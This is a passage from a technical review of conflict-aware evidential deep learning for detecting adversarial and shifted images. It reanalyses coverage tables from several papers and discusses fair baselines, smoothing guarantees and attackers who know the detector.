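The method needs changes that preserve the label, and which changes do so depends on the task. A digit rotated by 15 degrees is still the same digit, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. Even changes that preserve the label can confuse a network that was not trained on similar ones. When Barker and colleagues shifted digits by up to 4 pixels, in images 28 pixels wide, C-EDL gave a classification for only 62.6% of the ordinary digits. If the changes are too weak, the attack survives them. In the same tests, weak noise exposed far fewer attacked digits than rotation did.

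Dropout offers another way to get several outputs for one input. It randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training and using the variation in the outputs to measure uncertainty. Barker and colleagues tested a version of C-EDL that gets its outputs from dropout instead of altered copies and uses the same formulas for conflict.

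Dropout samples all come from the same attacked pixels, so they disagree only if the wrong answer depends on particular units in the network. Altered copies disagree if the wrong answer depends on the exact position or value of the pixels, which is closer to the way many attacks work. Altered copies gave better overall results in most of Barker and colleagues' comparisons. Dropout is easier to apply to data such as medical records, which have no obvious equivalent of rotation that preserves the label.

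C-EDL needs T runs of the network for each input, whereas standard EDL needs one. Barker and colleagues timed both versions on a whole dataset, which standard EDL processed in 1.15 seconds:

| Copies or samples | Altered copies | Dropout samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.53 s | 1.51 s |
| 5 | 5.12 s | 2.26 s |
| 10 | 9.18 s | 3.86 s |
| 50 | 48.32 s | 16.93 s |

They call the increase negligible, but five altered copies take about 4.5 times as long as standard EDL. That may be acceptable for small images on fast hardware, especially if the hardware can process the copies at the same time. The extra time matters more for a car's camera with a fixed time limit for each frame. Two or three runs may give much of the benefit, so T is worth tuning on the actual system.

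### What copies can miss

Altered copies come from the same image and go through the same network, so they reveal an error only if it changes from copy to copy. For example, a letter O given to a digit classifier still looks like a zero when rotated slightly, and the network may give strong evidence for a zero on all five copies. In that case, within-class variation and competition between classes are both low, so C-EDL keeps almost all of the evidence and accepts the letter.

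Ambiguous ordinary inputs cause false alarms here too, because the network may favour 1 at some rotations of a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and 7 at others. Training the network on rotated and shifted digits should reduce these false alarms. However, it may also make the network's mistakes more consistent across the copies, so a builder should measure coverage on attacked inputs again afterwards.

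An attacker can try to keep C low by searching for a change that fools the network in the same way on every altered copy.

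## Comparing conflict with simpler confidence scores

C-EDL runs the network five times for every input and has four settings to tune. The extra computation and tuning are worthwhile only if conflict between the runs reveals bad inputs that a simpler score from the same network would miss. The C-EDL experiments come close to testing this, but they compare methods that reject different shares of ordinary inputs, so the main results need some adjustment.

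### A fair test

All the scores should come from one trained network, because otherwise the comparison measures the networks as much as the scores. From an EDL output, a program can compute the largest probability, the entropy and the vacuity. The network's raw outputs z also give the energy score,

$$E=-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is high when no class has a large raw output. If the network converts raw outputs to evidence with an exponential, the sum is simply the total evidence. Energy and vacuity then rank all inputs identically, and reporting both adds nothing.

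A builder should also train an ordinary softmax network of the same design for comparison, because EDL training can make the confidence score worse. In Hu and colleagues' tests, for example, a softmax network's largest probability detected shifted images better than a standard evidential network's entropy. A conflict score that performs better than the evidential network's confidence score may therefore still perform worse than the softmax network's.

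The thresholds should come from ordinary held-out images used in neither training nor the final test. Each score's threshold should reject the same share of these images, say 5%. With 1,000 held-out images, the share of ordinary images rejected later will typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 by about 0.2. The thresholds should not depend on attacked or shifted images, since nobody running a real system knows in advance which ones will arrive.

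Here is an invented example of what goes wrong when the thresholds don't match:

| Ordinary inputs accepted | Attacked inputs accepted, using confidence | Attacked inputs accepted, using conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 35% |
| 85% | 10% | 14% |

Confidence is the better score in both rows. But an experimenter who set the confidence threshold to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and the conflict threshold to accept 85% would report that conflict cut the acceptance of attacked inputs from 30% to 14%. That drop would come entirely from rejecting another 10% of ordinary inputs.

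AUROC avoids this problem because it doesn't use a threshold, but it can hide differences that matter in use. Suppose one score ranks 90% of attacked inputs above every ordinary input and the other 10% below every ordinary input. A second score ranks every attacked input just below the most suspicious tenth of ordinary inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.9, but when 5% of ordinary inputs are rejected, the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches none. Reporting the share of attacks caught at two or three fixed rejection rates, alongside the AUROC, would reveal the difference.

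For attacked inputs, it also helps to count how many the system accepts and misclassifies. If it accepts 500 of 1,000 attacked images and classifies 450 of them correctly, its coverage is 50%, but it accepted a wrong classification for only 5% of the attacked images.

A method that runs the network several times should be compared with baselines that use the same number of runs. If it uses five altered copies of an input, the baselines are an ensemble of five networks and a plain average over the same five copies, without a conflict term. An even simpler baseline, which doesn't use evidence, is the share of copies whose predicted class differs from the original's.

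Conflict could also detect attacks less well than confidence and still be useful when combined with it. To check, one can pair each attacked input with an ordinary input that has nearly the same largest probability, then count how often the attacked one has the higher conflict. A result near 50% means conflict adds nothing to confidence. Conflict would add a lot in the earlier camera and lidar example, where an attacked and an ordinary input had almost the same confidence but very different κ.

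### C-EDL against standard EDL

Barker and colleagues ran every method ten times on six pairs of datasets, with one dataset in each pair supplying the ordinary images and the other the shifted ones. They compared C-EDL with standard EDL, six other methods that output Dirichlet distributions, and EDL++, which is C-EDL without the conflict adjustment. The main attack was projected gradient descent.

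The figures below are from the preprint. Each cell gives the coverage, in percent, of ordinary, shifted and attacked images:

| Ordinary and shifted data | Standard EDL | Averaging only (EDL++) | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 96.61 / 2.52 / 52.21 | 94.93 / 1.96 / 16.43 | 94.18 / 2.00 / 15.51 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 95.42 / 3.23 / 20.88 | 93.73 / 2.21 / 4.20 | 92.42 / 1.90 / 3.01 |
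| Digits, letters | 92.73 / 10.74 / 7.81 | 90.65 / 8.88 / 1.47 | 89.89 / 8.93 / 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 67.34 / 10.91 / 20.00 | 60.53 / 6.59 / 2.35 | 54.70 / 4.69 / 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.33 / 17.24 / 14.02 | 59.47 / 13.34 / 5.46 | 53.18 / 9.61 / 3.17 |
| Oxford Flowers, weeds | 63.67 / 8.87 / 13.57 | 51.73 / 5.61 / 6.94 | 47.50 / 1.78 / 1.93 |

C-EDL accepts far fewer attacked images than standard EDL on every pair. In the first row, standard EDL accepts more than half of the attacked images. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) that EDL is more robust to attacks because it generates less evidence for adversarial examples.

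Barker and colleagues call the loss of coverage on ordinary images marginal. That is fair for digits, where the loss is about 2 to 3 percentage points, but the loss is 10 to 16 points on the three photographic datasets. On Oxford Flowers, C-EDL abstains on more than half of the ordinary images.

They also point out that accuracy stays high throughout and conclude that none of the methods harms classification. But accuracy seems to cover only the images that a method accepts. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it is 97.29% for averaging and 97.98% for C-EDL. The conflict adjustment can't change a predicted class, so C-EDL's accuracy is probably higher because it accepts fewer of the hard images.

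Barker and colleagues set each threshold using validation images from both the ordinary and the shifted dataset, so methods differ in ordinary coverage and in how they trade it off against rejecting shifted images. Coverage also depends on the shifted dataset. Standard EDL accepts 96.61% of digits when the shifted images are clothing but only 92.73% when they are letters, which look more like digits.

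### What the conflict term adds to averaging

Averaging over the copies accounts for most of C-EDL's advantage. With digits and clothing, attacked coverage falls from 52.21% to 15.51%, and averaging alone produces 35.78 of those 36.70 points.

The conflict term's contribution is harder to judge because the term also lowers ordinary coverage. A rough correction is to assume that the averaging system rejects extra images at random until its ordinary coverage matches C-EDL's. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, its ordinary coverage would fall from 60.53% to 54.70%. It would then keep 90% of the images it had accepted, and its attacked coverage would fall from 2.35% to 2.12%. Tightening the threshold should work better than rejecting at random, so averaging's attacked coverage would probably be below 2.12%.

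| Ordinary and shifted data | Share of the fall due to averaging | Attacked coverage, averaging with random rejection | Attacked coverage, C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 97% | 16.30% | 15.51% |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 93% | 4.14% | 3.01% |
| Digits, letters | 99% | 1.46% | 1.41% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94% | 2.12% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 79% | 4.88% | 3.17% |
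| Oxford Flowers, weeds | 57% | 6.37% | 1.93% |

On the three digit pairs, the conflict term's benefit could be chance. On the pair of digits and clothing, attacked coverage is 16.43 ± 5.52 for averaging and 15.51 ± 6.09 for C-EDL. If those spreads are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the difference of 0.92 has a standard error of about 2.6. On the photographic pairs, the difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably real. But the conflict term also lowers ordinary coverage on those pairs by another 4 to 6 points, and measuring how much of the benefit would remain without that loss requires a test at equal ordinary coverage.

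The benefit is largest on Oxford Flowers, but with that dataset's 102 classes, even a complete contradiction between copies hardly changes C. This improvement may therefore come from C's response to ambiguous or weak evidence within each copy, which is much closer to how an ordinary confidence score responds.

Barker and colleagues conclude from the same comparison that diverse evidence isn't enough and that the conflict adjustment is also highly important, because C-EDL beats averaging in nearly every setting. The results support a weaker conclusion. For altered copies, the adjustment makes little difference on digits. It helps on photographs, but the unequal thresholds make it hard to tell how much.

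### Dropout samples

The conflict term matters more when the several outputs come from dropout instead of altered copies. The cells again give the coverage of ordinary, shifted and attacked images, in percent:

| Ordinary and shifted data | Averaging dropout samples | C-EDL with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, clothing | 93.35 / 7.55 / 38.81 | 92.14 / 1.77 / 21.62 |
| Digits, Japanese characters | 91.94 / 11.67 / 27.79 | 90.20 / 3.69 / 12.40 |
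| Digits, letters | 86.11 / 17.16 / 22.63 | 82.75 / 6.83 / 7.14 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 56.65 / 12.01 / 15.22 | 47.04 / 6.66 / 9.39 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 54.50 / 19.50 / 16.32 | 45.02 / 11.44 / 7.20 |
| Oxford Flowers, weeds | 54.20 / 6.00 / 5.55 | 42.33 / 1.02 / 1.14 |

On digits and clothing, the conflict term nearly halves average attacked coverage, to 21.62%, and lowers ordinary coverage by only 1.21 points. Random rejection would have reduced the attacked average only to 38.31%. This is the best evidence in the experiments that a conflict term can do something that averaging doesn't.

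Part of the reason, though, is that averaging dropout samples works badly. It accepts 7.55% of clothing images, three times as many as standard EDL with a single run. One overconfident sample can dominate an average of Dirichlet parameters. If four samples have the parameters (1, 1, 1), which means no evidence, and a fifth has (101, 1, 1), the average is (21, 1, 1) and the vacuity is only 0.13. C is 0.89 for these samples, and the shrinking raises the vacuity to 0.32. The conflict term may be correcting this kind of error, and using a median instead of an average might correct it too.

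With letters as the shifted data, C-EDL with dropout does no better than standard EDL with random rejection, even though it uses several runs and a conflict term where standard EDL uses one run. C-EDL accepts 7.14% of attacked images at 82.75% coverage of ordinary images. Standard EDL accepts 7.81% at 92.73% coverage, and if it rejected enough extra images at random to match C-EDL's coverage, it would accept about 6.97%.

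Altered copies usually work better than dropout as a source of predictions. Even without a conflict term, averaging over altered copies gives lower attacked coverage and higher ordinary coverage than C-EDL with dropout on five of the six pairs. The exception is Flowers, where C-EDL with dropout has the lowest attacked coverage of any method compared, 1.14%, but answers on only 42.33% of ordinary images. Barker and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that altered copies consistently do better.

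### Attack types and strengths

Barker and colleagues also varied the type and strength of the attack. As they strengthened projected gradient descent, standard EDL's coverage of attacked images rose to nearly 70%, while that of C-EDL with altered copies stayed below 20%. Against the fast gradient sign method, coverage stayed close to 0% for both versions of C-EDL. Both versions also did well against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and doesn't use the network's gradient.

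The attacked images probably started out as shifted images. One of the preprint's examples is a picture of clothing that gains evidence under attack until standard EDL accepts it as a digit. The curves point the same way. A very weak attack on ordinary digits would leave them almost unchanged, and C-EDL would accept roughly 94% of them, yet its coverage is low at every strength. (Counting only successful attacks could also produce low values.)

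If this reading is right, the experiments test whether an attacker can get an unfamiliar picture accepted. Most people would take "adversarial coverage" for a digit classifier to mean testing whether an attacker can turn a 4 into a 9 without being noticed, which the experiments don't do.

The main attack would then also be rather weak for its purpose. Standard EDL accepts 10.74% of letters but only 7.81% of the attacked images in that pair, so an attacker who wanted a letter accepted would have done better not to alter it. An attacker who knew about the detector and optimised for acceptance would presumably get different results.

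C-EDL had the lowest attacked coverage whether the system abstained based on differential entropy, total evidence or mutual information. Barker and colleagues also report the average distance between the attacked images' scores and the threshold, with negative values meaning rejection. On digits and clothing, this average is −5.50 for C-EDL and −2.89 for standard EDL. It is a poor guide to detection, because standard EDL accepts about half of those images even though their average is well within the rejection range. A minority with extreme scores must be pulling the average down.

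### Single-run methods and the missing baselines

Some single-run methods did about as well as C-EDL. According to *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), R-EDL removes the variance term from the EDL loss and treats a prior parameter as a setting to tune. On Oxford Flowers, R-EDL accepted 1.25% of attacked images and 64.78% of ordinary ones. C-EDL did worse on both, accepting 1.93% of attacked images and 47.50% of ordinary ones.

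On flowers, C-EDL had slightly lower shifted coverage than R-EDL, 1.78% against 2.34%. But if R-EDL rejected images at random until its ordinary coverage matched C-EDL's, its shifted coverage would be 1.72% and its attacked coverage 0.92%. R-EDL has no such advantage on digits and clothing, where it accepts 49.05% of attacked images, so its success on flowers doesn't make it a general defence.

S-EDL, which makes an existing network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input, was a strong alternative to C-EDL on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. It cut attacked coverage from 20.00% to 3.32% and lost less than 2 points of ordinary coverage compared with standard EDL. C-EDL cut attacked coverage further, to 1.25%, but lost more than 12 points of ordinary coverage. C-EDL might suit a system that passes refused images to a person, while S-EDL would be better for a system that has to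 answer most of the time.

With digits and clothing, density-aware EDL, which changes the training, accepts 28.74% of attacked images, while S-EDL accepts 48.80%. This pair is an exception to Barker and colleagues' more general argument that methods applied after training beat methods that change the training.

Every method in the preprint's main comparison outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The comparison doesn't include ensembles, or the largest softmax probability, entropy or energy from an ordinary classifier. The abstract of the published version claims improvements over EDL variants and "competitive baselines" but doesn't name them. It gives the same maximum reductions as the preprint, about 55% for shifted data and 90% for attacked data. These reductions are relative, so they can look large when few inputs were accepted to begin with.

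The most important missing comparison is with an ensemble. An ensemble of five networks needs as many runs per input as C-EDL with five copies, and it was the best detector of shifted inputs in Sulc's experiments. C-EDL's advantage over other evidential methods doesn't establish that it is better than an ensemble.

### Disagreement without evidence

Researchers measured disagreement between a network's outputs well before C-EDL. In 2018, Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal studied whether measures computed from dropout samples could detect adversarial images. One was the mutual information between a prediction and the network's weights, estimated as the entropy of the average of the sampled probability vectors minus the average of their entropies.

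If every sample gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, both the average and each sample have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If half of the samples are certain of one class and half are certain of the other, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit but each sample has an entropy of 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information thus distinguishes disagreement from ambiguity, which κ doesn't do unless one subtracts each source's conflict with itself. It also works with ordinary softmax outputs, so any evidential conflict score should have to outperform it on the same copies.

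Smith and Gal also found that dropout can fail to give high uncertainty where it should, and recommended combining it with ensembles. Their finding is consistent with the weaker results for dropout in the C-EDL experiments.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a more recent detector that measures instability with an ordinary classifier and uses evidence only at the end. The detector makes copies of each image, alters them at random with flips, blurring, compression and other changes, and classifies them. It records, among other things, how often the predicted class changes and what share of the copies disagree with the majority. If seven of ten copies are labelled as a stop sign and three as a speed limit, that share is 0.3. An EDL classifier then uses these measurements to decide whether the image is clean or belongs to one of five types of attack.

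They report an AUROC of 0.921 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, and better detection than softmax-based detectors. Their comparison concerns only the final classifier, though, and the disagreement can be measured without evidence. The system also learns from labelled examples of the attack types it is tested on, whereas C-EDL needs no attacked images for training. Its AUROC therefore doesn't measure how well it would detect a type of attack it hadn't seen.

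### The quantum conflict measure

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Conflict Measurement in Decision Making for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report direct success with a conflict measure on shifted inputs. They replace each mass with a complex number whose squared magnitude serves as the mass and whose angle, called the phase, carries additional information about reliability. The method does not require a quantum computer.

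Write q₁ and q₂ for the two sets of complex masses. The conflict between them is

$$\mathrm{QCI}=1-\left(\frac{|\langle q_1,q_2\rangle|}{\lVert q_1\rVert\,\lVert q_2\rVert}\right)^4,$$

where the product in the numerator counts two sets of classes as similar if they share most of their members, just as Jousselme's distance does, and if their phases are close.

On ImageNet, the detector built on this measure improved the average AUROC by 1.2% over the best rival and reduced FPR95 by 5.4%. FPR95 is normally the share of shifted inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ones. Dong and colleagues define it as the false positive rate at a 95% true negative rate, which would always be 5%, so they presumably mean the usual version. FPR95 is a good metric because it compares all methods at the same acceptance rate for ordinary inputs.

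The improvement may not come from conflict, because the measure scores an absence of evidence slightly higher than a strong contradiction. With all phases at zero, it gives 0.982 for two sources that contradict each other, one assigning 0.8 to a and the other 0.8 to b. With three classes, it gives 0.988 for one source that is certain of a and another that is wholly ignorant.

The measure can change when a class is refined, although Dong and colleagues list insensitivity to refinement among its properties. With two classes, it gives 0.9375 when one source is certain and the other is ignorant, and splitting the unsupported class in two raises this to 0.988. Dong and colleagues' example only adds a class that neither source supports, which leaves the value unchanged. The measure behaves like a distance between mass functions. That may be an advantage for finding shifted inputs, which often lack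 evidence, but it means the result can't be attributed to contradiction between sources.

### A score based on the margin

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing*, look for a better score using only a single EDL output. They show that one common EDL loss, the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, pushes a network towards large margins between the evidence for the true class and the evidence for the others, much as a support vector machine does. They propose that a valid uncertainty score should fall as the training loss for an input approaches its best possible value.

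This requirement is easy to try on the standard scores. In the following table the true class is the first of three, and the loss is the one that Li and colleagues analyse, without a penalty term:

| Evidence | Loss | Vacuity | Dissonance | 1 − largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0, 0) | 0.093 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.087 |
| (20, 20, 0) | 0.729 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.512 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

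Vacuity fails because misleading evidence for the second class lowers it while raising the loss. Dissonance fails too, since it is 0 for both the best output and the worst. The plain confidence score in the last column rises with the loss in all three rows. It would fail for a confident mistake, such as (0, 20, 0), but so would any score that treats the classes alike and doesn't use the correct label.

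Li and colleagues' own score measures how far the evidence for the target class is separated from the evidence for the rest, and they report good results on shifted inputs and on deciding when to abstain. It is an obvious alternative to any conflict score because it needs only one run. The reasoning behind it is less convincing for shifted inputs than for mistakes on ordinary ones, because the loss covers only labelled training data. A letter given to a digit classifier, for example, has no correct class whose evidence could be high.

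### Detection without reliable uncertainty

Shen and colleagues object more broadly to using evidence, either as a baseline or as an input to a conflict score. They find that an ideal network's evidence doesn't depend on the amount of training data, and conclude that EDL represents uncertainty poorly even when it does well on practical tasks. They think EDL is better understood as an energy-based detector of shifted inputs. This interpretation is quite natural because energy and vacuity are equivalent under an exponential conversion.

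Their argument doesn't rule out good detection, which needs only a relative measure, as Jürgens and colleagues noted. But it does weaken the usual explanation for C-EDL's success, that the network's outputs measure the evidence in each copy and the conflict score measures how much those outputs contradict each other. C-EDL would get the same results if it only measured how much an energy-like score varies under small changes to the input. Testing the energy score on altered copies with an ordinary softmax network could show whether evidence is needed at all.

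In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that the Dirichlet strength can partly reveal which class an input belongs to, and they trace this to the classes on which the network makes more mistakes. They suspect that the penalty on misleading evidence is the cause, because it seems to mix the uncertainty of ambiguous inputs with that of unfamiliar ones. If they are right, vacuity partly predicts errors, as confidence does, and the two will differ less in a comparison than the theory implies.

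A threshold that gives 95% ordinary coverage overall could give 99% for nine classes and 59% for the tenth. The detector would then refuse about two in five ordinary members of the tenth class, so a fair comparison should report ordinary coverage for each class as well as the average.

There are two kinds of reply to the critics, one of which defends the existing loss. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* derives a training objective from statistical theory and presents the result as a validation of standard EDL's design, which its inventors had chosen largely by experiment. A justified loss would make EDL less arbitrary, but it wouldn't by itself show that a trained network outputs less evidence for unfamiliar inputs, which still has to be tested on such inputs.

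The other reply is to accept much of the criticism and change the model. Shen and colleagues themselves suggest adding uncertainty about the network's weights, which takes more computation. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* mixes an evidential prediction with a softmax prediction. The evidential part gets the weight α₀/(α₀ + τ), where α₀ is the total of the evidential parameters, and the softmax part gets the rest. With τ = 10, a total of 40 gives the evidential part a weight of 0.8, while a total of 3 gives it 0.23. When evidence is scarce, the model therefore relies mostly on the softmax prediction, which EDL was designed to replace.

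## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

A detector that catches 99% of attacks in an experiment may catch none in use. Suppose 1,000 different small changes to an image would make a classifier give a wrong answer, and 990 of them also push the conflict score above the detector's threshold. An attacker who targets only the classifier has no reason to prefer the other ten, so the detector catches about 99% of such attacks. An attacker who knows about the detector optimises against both and looks for one of the ten. Security depends on whether this attacker can find one, and the experiment measured only how rare they are.

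Earlier detectors have a poor record. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten of them and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought.

### What the attacker wants

Attackers can have three different aims, and conflict responds differently to each:

| Aim | Example | Effect on conflict |
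|---|---|---|
| Change the label | A 4 becomes a 9 | Rises if the change fools some sources but not others |
| Make a wrong answer look certain | The system accepts the 9 without hesitation | Falls to the level of an ordinary input |
| Make a right answer look uncertain | The system refuses a clear photograph of a stop sign | Rises |

An attacker who only wants a different label can stop just past the decision boundary, where both a conflict score and a plain confidence score have a good chance of catching the attack. Testing against only this attacker therefore overstates how well any detector works.

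To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker has to make every source support the same wrong class or suppress the evidence from those that don't. In the earlier example, the attacked camera outputs (0, 300, 0), the lidar still outputs (27, 0, 0), and the conflict mass κ is 0.891. If the lidar's evidence drops to (3, 0, 0), κ falls to 0.495. If it drops to nothing, κ is 0 and the wrong class has a probability of 0.993. A detector that uses only κ would miss this, so it should also raise an alarm when a source that normally outputs plenty of evidence outputs little.

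An attacker who wants correct answers refused has the easiest task against a conflict detector, because making one source disagree is enough. Suppose there are five sources and an attack flips each independently with a probability of 20%. The attack flips all five only 0.03% of the time, but flips at least one 67% of the time. Adding sources therefore makes it harder to hide a wrong answer but easier to cause a false alarm. If a person reviews the refused inputs, this attacker can send more than that person can handle. In most results tables, low coverage on attacked inputs counts as a success, even though it is what this attacker wants.

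### Attacks on Dirichlet-based uncertainty

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked four kinds of network that output Dirichlet parameters. EvNet is Sensoy's EDL, but their loss for it omits the penalty on misleading evidence. PriorNet trains on examples of shifted inputs, and DDNet trains to imitate an ensemble. PostNet estimates how common an input's features are, using a density estimate in a low-dimensional feature space (Charpentier, 2024, *Uncertainty Estimation for Independent and Non-Independent Data*). The main uncertainty score was differential entropy.

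The first attack used projected gradient descent aimed at the label. On unaltered data, uncertainty was a good guide to which answers were right, but it was a much worse one under attack.

They also checked whether uncertainty separated attacked inputs from unaltered ones, using the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR). Like AUROC, this measures ranking, but chance equals the share of inputs that belong to the class being sought. If half of the inputs are attacked, chance is 0.5 and the lowest possible value is 0.307. The results on CIFAR-10 for attacks of increasing size were:

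| Network | Size 0.1 | Size 0.5 | Size 1.0 | Size 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | 0.484 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.425 |
| PostNet | 0.634 | 0.421 | 0.329 | 0.312 |
| PriorNet | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.492 | 0.354 |
| DDNet | 0.558 | 0.573 | 0.387 | 0.314 |

EvNet stays a little below chance throughout. PostNet and DDNet end close to the minimum, so they were more certain about nearly every attacked image than about nearly every unaltered one. Pushing the images further past the boundary was enough to raise certainty, even though the attacks weren't designed to do so.

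PostNet did much better on a table of motor measurements, where it scored 0.990 at size 4.0. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that its density estimate detects large changes to such data. At size 0.5, however, it scored only 0.369 on the same table.

The next attacks targeted the uncertainty itself. One raised the differential entropy of CIFAR-10 images so that they looked shifted, and the other lowered it for photographs of house numbers so that they looked ordinary. The AUC-PR for telling the two datasets apart was:

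| Network | No attack | CIFAR-10 attacked, size 0.2 | CIFAR-10 attacked, size 0.5 | House numbers attacked, size 0.2 | House numbers attacked, size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvNet | 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.217 | 0.465 | 0.346 |
| PostNet | 0.818 | 0.472 | 0.224 | 0.407 | 0.233 |
| PriorNet | 0.544 | 0.300 | 0.179 | 0.307 | 0.195 |
| DDNet | 0.828 | 0.592 | 0.289 | 0.572 | 0.208 |

At larger sizes, several values settle at exactly 0.154, the lowest AUC-PR possible when the task is to find the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images among 26,032 house numbers. Kopetzki and colleagues describe the house numbers as the class to find, but in that case no value could be below about 0.51. If the CIFAR-10 images are the class to find, chance is 0.278, and six of the eight results at size 0.5 are below it.

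None of this tests conflict directly. But κ, dissonance and C are all functions of the same Dirichlet parameters, so an attacker who can change those parameters this easily is already partway to manipulating any score computed from them.

### What smoothing adds

In the published version of their paper, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that training on attacked inputs had only a minor effect, while median smoothing made the networks significantly more robust. Median smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the score for each copy, and takes the median score.

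With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this guarantees that an attack of size r, measured as the straight-line distance between the attacked and unattacked images, can't raise the median score above the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the scores for the unattacked image's noisy copies, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For r = σ, that is the 84th percentile. If 84% of an ordinary image's noisy copies score below the alarm threshold, no attack of that size can trigger the alarm. If 84% of a bad image's noisy copies score above the threshold, no attack of that size can silence it.

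The guarantee covers attackers who know the detector, because it holds for every change of that size. It also works for any score, so a builder could smooth κ or dissonance in the same way. But smoothing requires many runs per input, and the guarantee is useless if noise alone already scatters the scores across the threshold.

The 2020 preprint has figures for a related guarantee. Kopetzki and colleagues used a threshold on differential entropy to label each image as ordinary or shifted, then certified, by a method called randomized smoothing, that no small change could alter that label. For EvNet, the percentages of images that received a correct and certified label were:

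| Noise σ | CIFAR-10, normal training | House numbers, normal training | CIFAR-10, trained with noise | House numbers, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53.2 | 54.9 | 58.9 | 92.9 |
| 0.2 | 58.3 | 48.1 | 56.6 | 74.4 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 94.3 | 63.9 | 85.6 |

The bottom row shows that the detection rate on shifted images can be misleading on its own. With normal training and σ = 0.5, the network certified 94.3% of house numbers as shifted, but it also wrongly certified 82.8% of CIFAR-10 images as shifted. A certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable, so a certified decision can still be wrong. Training with noise cut the share of wrongly certified CIFAR-10 images to 34.2%, which is still far too high for most uses.

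*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) continues this line of work. It argues that experiments alone leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. It also claims that nobody had explicitly defined robustness guarantees for models that quantify uncertainty, which seems to overlook the work of Kopetzki and colleagues.

### Evidential adversarial training

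Another approach is to train the network to limit how far an attack can move its evidence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, from July 2026, does this with the penalty described earlier, which compares the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters for clean and attacked images. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, each parameter and the total strength change by at most 10.5%, and each probability by at most 22%. Training makes these changes small on the training images but can't guarantee that they will be small on new ones.

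The system abstains when the entropy of the predicted probabilities is high. Entropy here measures only confidence, so the study tests evidential training but not whether conflicting evidence can be used to detect adversarial inputs.

The main test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 8/255 of its range. The main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. It mixes accuracy with the quality of the ranking. For an error rate e,

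$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=\tfrac12e^2+e(1-e)(1-\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where AUROC measures how well uncertainty ranks wrong answers above right ones. Solving for AUROC gives the last column below. EV-AT is the evidential method, and the others are adversarial training methods without evidence.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, attacked | Implied AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
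| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 2.79% | 12.32% | 0.975 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 3.58% | 11.26% | 0.939 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 3.48% | 11.27% | 0.932 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 2.20% | 10.70% | 0.970 |

EV-AT has the lowest AUGRC on both clean and attacked images, and clearly the best accuracy on clean ones. Under attack, it is slightly less accurate than two of the other methods but better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Standard adversarial training separates them just as well, so EV-AT's advantage over it comes from making fewer errors.

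The results in the last column are suspiciously good. The same calculation on clean images gives EV-AT an AUROC of 0.856, so uncertainty apparently identifies errors better on attacked images than on clean ones. This is probably because AutoAttack tries only to change the predicted label. In its standard form, it returns the original image when it fails, so the attacked set consists of untouched images that the network classifies correctly and altered ones that it misclassifies, many of them probably near the decision boundary. An attacker who wanted wrong answers accepted would presumably do better than AutoAttack, but the main text reports no attack on the entropy score.

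Even this attack limits what a system can safely answer. In a comparison with a different kind of data augmentation, three rival methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted answers.

Attacking the evidence during training also turns out not to matter much for EV-AT. Training on ordinary label attacks instead slightly improved the average AUGRC, from 6.67% to 6.38% (lower is better). Replacing the evidential loss with the usual cross-entropy raised it to 7.88%.

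### Which attacks C-EDL has faced

An attacker can compute an adversarial change to an image in two ways. The first uses only the underlying EDL network and a single copy of the image, and the attacker then gives the changed image to C-EDL. The second, which is the only one that tests C-EDL as a defence, uses the whole procedure, including the altered copies, the conflict score C, the shrinking of the evidence and the decision to abstain.

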